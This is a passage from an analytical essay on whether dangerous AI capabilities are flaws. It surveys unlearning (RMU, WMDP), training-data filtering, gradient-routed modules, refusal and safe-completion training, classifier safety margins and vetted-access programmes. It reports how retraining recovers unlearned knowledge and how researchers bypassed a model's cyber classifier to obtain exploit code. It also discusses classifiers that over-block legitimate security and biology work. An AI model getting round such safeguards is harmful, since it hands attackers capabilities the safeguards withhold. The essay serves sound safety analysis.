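Grades and access programmes leave the dangerous capability in the model, but a developer could try to remove it. If a developer can delete the knowledge that helps someone make a weapon without changing anything else, that knowledge looks like a flaw. An injured person could also point to a safer design, as the Port Authority did with the fertilizer that would not detonate. If the model also loses the ability to develop vaccines or repair software, the danger looks more like one side of a useful skill, as one would expect on the other two views.

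If dangerous knowledge can be removed and the useful part kept, that is evidence that the dangerous knowledge is a weakness, but it isn't proof. Anyone can take the radio out of a car even though the radio isn't a flaw, and some real faults have no known fix.

Most experiments remove a model's knowledge of a whole subject, such as virology, and check that the model still knows other subjects. It is harder to remove only the virology that helps a weapon-maker and keep what helps a doctor, because both may need the same knowledge.

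### Unlearning

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge or skills. To tell whether it has worked, researchers need a test of that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides both a test and an unlearning method, and much later work builds on them.

The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Specialists wrote the questions, which cost more than $200,000 to produce. A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so the specialists asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. They held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the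 public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the more sensitive ones.

A low score suggests that a model lacks the facts a weapon-maker would need, but a high score shows less, because a model can know many facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

The unlearning method is called RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU spoils these numbers when the text is hazardous and leaves them alone when it is not:

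1. The developer makes two copies of the trained model and keeps one unchanged for reference.
2. The developer collects "forget" texts, such as the biology papers behind the test questions, and harmless "retain" texts. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles for the harmless set.
3. The developer picks a random direction **u** and keeps it fixed from then on.
4. On forget texts, training pushes the second copy's activations at one chosen layer towards *c***u**, where *c* is a number that sets how large they become. The target is the same whatever the text is about, so it carries no information.
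5. On retain texts, training holds the activations close to those of the unchanged copy.

In symbols, training minimizes *L* = *L*(forget) + *α* × *L*(retain). For each token *t*, the two parts average these squared distances:

- *L*(forget): ‖*M*(new, *t*) − *c***u**‖²
- *L*(retain): ‖*M*(new, *t*) − *M*(old, *t*)‖²

Here *M* stands for the activations at the chosen layer, and a larger *α* puts more weight on preserving the harmless knowledge. Only three layers change, but on hazardous text they give the later layers unusable inputs.

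Li and colleagues tried to remove dangerous knowledge from three open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after. Guessing would score 25%. The general test consists of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
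| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The removal was less clean than the general average in these figures suggests. Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which a medical student or a junior security engineer would notice. Li and colleagues say that the method unlearns too much.

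The researchers prepared sets of harmless biology and computing texts to protect the neighbouring subjects. But RMU worked better with unrelated texts, because harmless material too similar to the forget set risked reteaching the model what it was supposed to unlearn. They left chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

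O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. The unlearned models scored lower than that, so RMU seems to have disrupted how they handled the whole subject, including sensible guessing, which is cruder than deleting a list of facts.

A likely reason is the way a model stores what it learns. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) explains that information from one training example is spread across many parameters, and that a single parameter usually carries information about many examples. Knowledge about pathogens, for example, isn't stored separately from everything else. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tries to refine RMU for this reason, by aiming its disturbance at particular features instead of applying it indiscriminately.

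### Durability in open-weight models

By training the models further, researchers have since recovered much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Unlearning had apparently suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

How much this matters depends on who holds the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers decides what further training customers may do, and can apply unlearning after that training, before anyone uses the model. Users of an open-weight model can retrain it themselves, so removal is useful only to the extent that undoing it is difficult or expensive. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not deal with relearning in open models.

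This also affects whether dangerous knowledge counts as a flaw. Once a supplier fixes an SQL injection bug in a web form, the bug does not come back when a customer edits the page. Suppressed knowledge is still in the model and can return, so suppressing it is more like adding a safeguard than fixing a flaw.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

A model cannot recover what it never learned, so several groups have tried removing hazardous texts before training. In the most thorough public test, O'Brien and colleagues trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only the filtering.

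Their filter used a list of 6,178 specialist terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version ran the flagged documents through a classifier and kept the harmless ones. In tests, the list caught about 98% of the relevant documents, but around half of what it flagged was harmless. Even the version of the filter that used the most compute added less than 1% to the total for training.

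O'Brien and colleagues removed the WMDP biology questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer separately, the score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than chance. The average on general tests fell by about half a percentage point. When they used the milder filter for the last stage of training, that average rose by nearly two points and the biology scores stayed low.

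The filtering's effect also survived 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this is not a large amount in absolute terms. They think the greater difficulty for an attacker may be getting good training material, since even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce.

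However carefully the documents are chosen, filtering can't stop a model from helping a user who already has the right paper. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked filtered models these questions with and without the abstract. The models answered well when they had the abstract. They had lost the stored facts but could still read biology.

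This could be an advantage for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that its developer could give only trusted users access to a library of dual-use material. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because users can give the model any material they like. Adding a technique related to RMU made the filtered models worse at using such material, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried resisted every attack.

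Their models were also weak by current standards. The unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, and none had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. A stronger model might infer the missing facts from the ordinary biology it still learns.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a wider range of weapons, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed the worst, and trained new models on the rest. In a model they describe only as medium-sized, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance, (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25). Tests of prose, code, mathematics, science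 and general knowledge showed no significant drop.

The reduction of a third is smaller than it sounds, because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that know the subject well. Chen and colleagues also found that an overly strict filter mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents didn't help on real ones, and adding it as a second check left the model slightly better at the harmful questions than no filtering at all. Defining harmful content is evidently hard, even for people who know what they are looking for.

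Some companies already filter dangerous knowledge out of their training data. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), says the company removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large developers have the resources to do this but reveal very little about it. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a commercial model never learned something or withholds it in its answers.

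Discarding a whole document because of a few sentences is wasteful, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A classifier used context to mark the medical tokens, since "virus" may refer to influenza or to malware. In the more drastic of two versions, they replaced each marked token with a blank.

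The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance fell slightly in biology and did not fall measurably in other subjects. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much further training after token filtering as after RMU.

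Rathi and Radford also tested a common objection, that a model has to understand dangerous material to refuse to discuss it. After refusal training, the models trained on text with medical words blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered other questions normally. A model seems to need only to recognize that a subject is unfamiliar to refuse it. But the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily teach them to answer questions about neurology and refuse questions about infectious disease.

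This is good evidence that a developer can remove one subject from a model and keep neighbouring subjects, but it does not show that anyone can remove only the dangerous part of a subject. The filtered models lost the medical knowledge that patients need along with the rest of medicine, and an equally effective biology filter would also remove knowledge used in vaccine research.

### Putting the knowledge in removable parts

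Another approach, based on *gradient routing*, lets the model learn the dangerous subject but controls where the knowledge goes. In ordinary training, each piece of text can change any of the model's parameters, but gradient routing lets the developer decide which ones a given text may change. In an example from a talk titled *Gradient Routing*, text containing a word such as "forest" may change only a few chosen parameters, so what the model learns about trees collects in those parameters, which the developer can delete later.

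Gradient routing tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. In any large collection of text, some hazardous documents will slip past the classifier, and a model trained on the filtered text learns from all of them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an improved form of gradient routing and a test in which some of the biology texts had no label. The unlabelled texts mostly changed the parameters already set aside for biology. Once those parameters have begun to specialize, further learning about biology tends to concentrate in them.

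The most developed version so far is GRAM, which stands for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model, beside a large core that is always active. If *x* is what enters a layer, the output of this part of the layer is

core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …

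where each *m* is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 if not. Training then goes as follows:

1. On virology text, the core and the virology module work together to predict the next token. The module learns from every batch of such text, and the core from only some of them. In the main experiment it was about half.
2. On general text, the core always learns. Now and then a randomly chosen module is switched on as well, so that the core works equally well with or without it.
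3. After training, the developer deletes the virology module or sets its *m* to 0, and most of the specialist knowledge goes with it.

In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues used models with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each module can be switched on or off, so a single training run gives 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

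Roland and colleagues report results as a *compute ratio*. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training, so a lower ratio on a removed subject means better removal. With accurate labels, GRAM closely matched filtering on both kept and removed subjects. When they removed half the labels, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. GRAM also resisted a limited amount of further training about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method applied after training mostly failed.

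A ratio of 0.60 is far from zero. Some of what remains is probably ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which help to predict any English text. Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between having knowledge of a subject and lacking it widened as the models grew. Nobody has yet shown that this trend holds for the far larger commercial models, but if it does, removal will work better on them than these figures suggest.

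Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, but not what the models can help a person do. They also did not test how the modules perform after a developer trains the model further as a chatbot. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. It also says some dual-use capabilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

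Another difficulty is that some models can work out the missing knowledge for themselves. Replying to a reader's question, Roland and colleagues argued that removal would still help, because a user would first have to feed the model large amounts of virology. This takes more computing power, and a developer that hosts the model could notice it. Users can run an open-weight model themselves, so the extra computing power is then the only obstacle.

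GRAM is the best evidence so far that a developer can remove dangerous knowledge without much harm to the rest. But its design fits the dual-use view better than the flaw view, because it is meant to give virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else. No developer would offer trusted customers a way to restore a flaw such as a SQL injection vulnerability. A supporter of the flaw view can still answer that once a developer can turn modules off, selling the public a model with all of them on is bad design.

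### Biology

Specialist biology is the most promising case for removal. Much of WMDP tests precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering works for scientific knowledge, since a developer can leave out the few sources that contain a given fact.

Useful knowledge is harder to keep the closer it is to the dangerous knowledge being removed. RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology, an over-strict filter removed ordinary chemistry and biology, and even careful token filtering removed a little biology.

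Knowing a fact is also different from solving a problem. Someone whose virus culture has failed to grow needs help checking the temperature, the cells, the age of the sample and many other ordinary things. Most of this is general laboratory know-how that honest researchers use every day, and a filter aimed at weapons would leave it in place. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions do not measure this kind of help directly. The evidence supports the claim that some hazardous facts can be removed, but it does not show whether a model without them would be much less useful to someone who already had a laboratory and a collection of papers.

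### Cybersecurity

RMU lowered scores on the cybersecurity questions too, but many of those questions concern well-known attack tools and techniques. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted other such papers. A model could do badly on both tests and still find a bug by reading the code carefully.

Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) gives more direct evidence about the skill itself. It reports that the model's cyber skills were not explicitly trained but emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. It also reports that these improvements made the model substantially better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

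They compared Mythos Preview with earlier Anthropic models in two tests. One used vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, all of which Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control of the program in another 29 cases.

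The other test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program takes in data. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash each model could cause, from tier 1 (a simple crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
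| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

Knowledge that helps people repair software is hard to separate from knowledge that helps them attack it, as one of the model's discoveries shows. The model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Part of the problem was that the program checked where a range of data ended but not where it began. From that description, an engineer would know which check to add and an attacker would know where to look. The maintainers have since patched the bug.

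The figures above measure only attack skill, so they do not show how much the model improved at patching. Anthropic also compared whole models that differ in many ways, so the fact that two skills rose together does not prove that developers cannot train one without the other.

Opus 4.6 is a partial counterexample because it was useful for repair but poor at attack. A month earlier, Anthropic had described it as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and its success rate at writing exploits unaided was close to zero. Writing exploits may just be harder, so that any model that becomes good enough at programming will acquire the skill. Anthropic's account suggests this. But if writing exploits also depends on specialized techniques, a developer might be able to withhold those and keep the rest.

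Even if removal succeeded, it would hinder defenders, because security testers write exploits too. In 2024, Li and colleagues warned that unlearning could harm defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity, and proposed giving approved users the unrestricted model. Anthropic made a similar choice with Mythos Preview, which it kept intact and first released to a limited group.

### Persuasion, and what would settle each case

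It is unclear what a developer would remove to make a model less able to manipulate people, because a manipulative message and a doctor's good advice both depend on clear writing and a sense of what the reader cares about. Filtering training data has also worked less well against harmful behaviour than against scientific facts. O'Brien and colleagues point to models trained without toxic text, some of which were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered models. They suggest that a tendency, unlike a fact, does not depend on a few identifiable documents.

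Most experiments so far were too small to decide between the views, or measured the wrong thing. A better experiment would train two large models identically except for the removal, then compare them on realistic work rather than exam questions. For an open-weight model, researchers would also have to check that the difference survives further training. One clear success would show that a developer can remove the dangerous side of a skill and keep the useful side. Failures would be weaker evidence that this is impossible, because someone might still find a better method, but the evidence would be stronger if several unrelated methods failed in the same way.

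| Domain | Result that would favour the flaw view | Result that would favour the other views |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | The altered model is no help with the steps towards a weapon, even with the relevant papers to hand, and helps vaccine researchers as much as its twin does. | Every version that fails at the dangerous steps is also worse at ordinary virology. |
| Cybersecurity | The altered model finds and patches bugs as well as its twin does but cannot turn them into working exploits. | Whenever exploit-writing gets worse, patching gets worse by a similar amount. |
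| Persuasion | The altered model explains and advises as well as its twin does but can no longer manipulate people when asked to. | The model becomes less manipulative only by becoming worse at explaining things. |

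## How refusal and access control differ from repairing a defect

Developers do not yet have a reliable way to remove a dangerous skill from a leading model, so most of them try to control how people use it. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen its use with classifiers, or give the full version only to customers they have vetted. These measures leave the skill in the model, whereas a software patch removes the defect.

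After an engineer rewrites the faulty query in the SQL injection example, the user wiley can still type the same string, but the site only searches for an item with that name. The fix doesn't depend on identifying wiley as an attacker. Honest customers lose nothing and may even benefit, because the apostrophe in "O'Neill's map" no longer breaks the query. The bug needs no further work once the new code is running.

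An engineer patching software has a specific defect to remove and can check that it is gone. This is true even though some patches break other features, some fix only part of a vulnerability, and customers can take months to install them.

Security teams also use measures that leave a bug in place. A web application firewall sits in front of a site and blocks requests that look like attacks. It would probably stop wiley's string, but it might also stop a customer who searches for a book of SQL examples. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes such firewall rules as a way to reduce exposure while fixes roll out. The form behind the firewall is still faulty, so having a safeguard does not prove that a product is sound. A dangerous capability, though, usually has no patch on the way, so the safeguard has to keep working for as long as people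 use the model.

### From refusals to safe completions

Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that models need safeguards because dangerous content is much like the legitimate content they produce every day, and by default a model tries to do what the user asks.

Refusal training changes how a model tends to respond to dangerous requests without removing its ability to carry them out. The developer shows the model examples of dangerous requests with suitable refusals, then rewards it for refusing new ones in the same way. When AISI switched off the cyber safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model broke into the simulated network on every run.

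Refusals can also depend too much on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same electrical figures needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other began by asking how to light the charge, and o3 refused. Either user could have been planning a display or a bomb, but a model that must either comply or refuse has to treat the request as one or the other. The same problem comes up constantly in biology and cybersecurity.

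For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training so that it judges the answer more than the user's apparent intent. The model first studies examples of three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on further requests while two other models score its answers between 0 and 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is

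*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a detailed answer to the firework question gets *h* = 1 but *s* = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the safety rules and lists the figures to request from the manufacturer might get *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful answer that stays within the rules. OpenAI calls such answers *safe completions*.

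OpenAI also changed its rules on crime. Previously, the model had to refuse if a user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing. Now an answer is considered unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not a procedure for stealing one.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. According to an AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. People who judged a sample of 2,000 prompts, without seeing OpenAI's rules, reached similar conclusions:

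| Comparison | Share of answers judged safe | Share of comparisons in which the answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental models: refusals / safe completions | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.30 / 0.53 |
| o3 / GPT-5 Thinking | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.32 / 0.56 |

The large gain in helpfulness appears in both comparisons, but the gain in safety is smaller and less certain. In the controlled experiment, the AI grader's safety scores rose on dual-use prompts but fell slightly on malicious requests for help with crimes. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the two experimental models were about equally safe.

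Unsafe answers also became less harmful. The grader rated the harm moderate or high in 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to the biology prompts, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Some of the difference may come from GPT-5 being a better model in general.

This training does not remove the knowledge. GPT-5 withheld the electrical figures that o3 had supplied, but there is no reason to think it was worse at the arithmetic. Safe completions may even need a model that knows the subject well. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, which were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, would struggle to decide which details to leave out.

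### Four grades and a safety margin

A classifier works outside the model, so a developer can change it without retraining the model. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, but from a model that cannot reason well enough to complete the most dangerous tasks.

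Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers to distinguish four grades of request:

| Grade | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power supply, hiding an intrusion | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a network by attacking it, finding bugs that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
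| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding bugs that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing a known vulnerability, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, although some blocks will happen by mistake |

Even the prohibited grade includes some legitimate work. Defenders regularly practise evading detection to test whether their alarms work. Anthropic prohibits this because it judges that such skills help attackers far more than defenders. In the high-risk grade, the same action may be a crime or legitimate paid work, depending on who does it and whether the network's owner has agreed, so a classifier that sees only the request often cannot distinguish the two.

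Anthropic therefore adds a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin blocks some harmless requests, but it also makes small jailbreaks less dangerous, because someone who gets slightly past the block is still far from getting dangerous help.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon bypassed this safeguard with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The incident led to a US export-control order, although Anthropic considered the work routine and within the margin. The company trained an improved classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Unlike repairing the search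 form, which does not make the rest of the website worse, closing a jailbreak may well inconvenience the developer's other customers.

Suppose users send a model 10 million requests, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are harmful and 9,999,000 are legitimate. Suppose also that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Blocks | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
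| Harmful requests | 990 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |

Only about 1% of the blocks (990 of 100,980) are correct. The classifier makes errors on a small share of requests, but harmful requests are so rare that the errors far outnumber them.

The classifier may still be worth having. As in the calculation about refusing everyone, let *H* be the harm prevented by stopping one harmful request and *B* the benefit lost by blocking one legitimate request. The classifier does more good than harm if 990 × *H* is greater than 99,990 × *B*, so *H* must be more than 101 times *B*. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model helps by reducing *B*.

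Now suppose the developer widens the margin, so that the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests but also blocks 5% of legitimate ones. It then stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 399,960 more legitimate ones. The wider margin is worthwhile only if *H* is more than 44,440 times *B*. That could easily be true for a question about making a virus spread, but is very unlikely for a request to find a bug in a small shop's website.

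The safeguards also burden some users more than others. Anthropic estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found the system rerouting his routine work on incident response and basic forensics, according to CSO, a magazine for security managers. Both accounts can be true, because the average includes many people who never ask about security, and most of the blocks may fall on those who do. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026).

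Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic announced an update that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. People could now get more help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model was still no use for professional research or drug development. Some of that research is dangerous. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

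Developers can also loosen restrictions. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which was at least as good at cyber tasks as its predecessor. Yet its *System Card* (2026) announced that all users could now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic could make this change because it was weighing benefit against danger, and that balance can shift even if the model's skill stays the same or improves.

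### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards in some areas. Anthropic first provided it to a small group of organisations that defend networks or run important infrastructure, through Project Glasswing, a programme it runs in collaboration with the US government.

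Suppose a Glasswing partner asks Mythos 5 to write an exploit for a bug in the partner's own software. The model writes it, and the partner uses it to check that a patch works. If a stranger sends the same request to Fable 5, the classifier flags it and the weaker model replies. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same parameters, so the skill that helps the partner test a patch is the same one that would be dangerous if the stranger could use it.

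This counts against the view that the skill is a flaw, since a flaw in the model would be in both products and the partner would want it repaired. A supporter can reply that a product is more than its main ingredient. A hospital pharmacy may stock morphine for trained staff, but a company that sold the same morphine in sweet shops would be selling a dangerous product. By this reasoning, Mythos 5 can be a sound product for vetted defenders, while Fable 5 without its classifiers would have a defective design. The reply works, but it places the defect in the missing safeguard and the terms of sale rather than in the skill.

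Anthropic has since widened access to the less restricted model. Organisations can apply through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In May 2026, OpenAI's scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, had three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 for verified defenders, and a more permissive model called GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialists. OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request to write a demonstration exploit for a published vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write the exploit, though it might offer safer help, such as a program that looks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user then asked to have the exploit run against a live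 website, the version for defenders declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead.

OpenAI trained the specialist model mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. Specialists who passed the stricter checks therefore mainly got a model that refused fewer requests. Even verified defenders could not use their access to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. Access control also gives the developer new things to defend, such as the defenders' accounts. OpenAI required stronger protection for these accounts, which makes sense because a thief who took one over would gain the defender's permissions.

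OpenAI's later specialist model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is more capable, and its use is restricted. OpenAI trained it to find exploitable vulnerabilities and develop fixes while staying within the limits that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first.

Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* lists five ways a developer can respond to a risky request: allow it, allow it and monitor the user, allow it after some verification, refuse it and monitor the user, or simply refuse it. Irregular recommends verification for advanced techniques, because the people who need them are fewer and usually work for an organisation that the developer can check, while beginners' techniques are easy to find elsewhere. A developer might also consider a vulnerability's age, refusing requests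 for an exploit if the bug was disclosed yesterday but allowing them if the bug is old and most systems should have patched it.

Managed access could also apply to the specialized AI tools that biologists use to design proteins. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND to control access to biological AI tools and the data used to build them. Steph Guerra, who led the work, is more worried about open tools from universities and research institutes than about pharmaceutical companies' tools, which are mostly private already. She suggests tiers of access that would restrict the data most useful for making a weapon but still let legitimate scientists use it. Restrictions could slow research in a field that has benefited from sharing its data freely, and they would come too late for tools people have already downloaded.

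### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A developer may need to restrict access to what a model has discovered as well as to the model itself. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic made both public.

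The companies handled their next findings differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

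The companies stress that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. System owners can repair their systems by moving to newer post-quantum cryptography standards, which use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to use the findings while the owners of millions of systems replace the old cryptography. After that, the findings will be worth much less to an attacker, but the models will still be good at cryptography and will still need safeguards. Secrecy may end before this repair is finished, because other developers could make the same discoveries. The joint statement points out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

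The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming exclusive to two companies and the officials they consult. Outsiders cannot easily judge the danger because the companies have not named an affected algorithm. Official accounts have not helped much. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

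The companies' best answer is that publishing a method before people have replaced the old cryptography would help attackers most. That justifies a delay, which security researchers often agree to while a supplier prepares a patch, but not permanent secrecy. The companies themselves say that people come to trust cryptographic systems because they survive repeated attempts to break them, and cryptographers cannot learn much from an attack they are not allowed to see.

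### Objections to controlling access

A patch works the same way for everyone, but access control requires someone to decide who is trustworthy. Usually that is now the company selling the model, which may prefer large customers and has no obligation to explain its decision to a researcher it turns away. Governments make similar decisions about exports, but under published rules. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It has called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, and researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested its safeguards. These tests can show how strong the safeguards are, but not whether the company is giving access to the right people.

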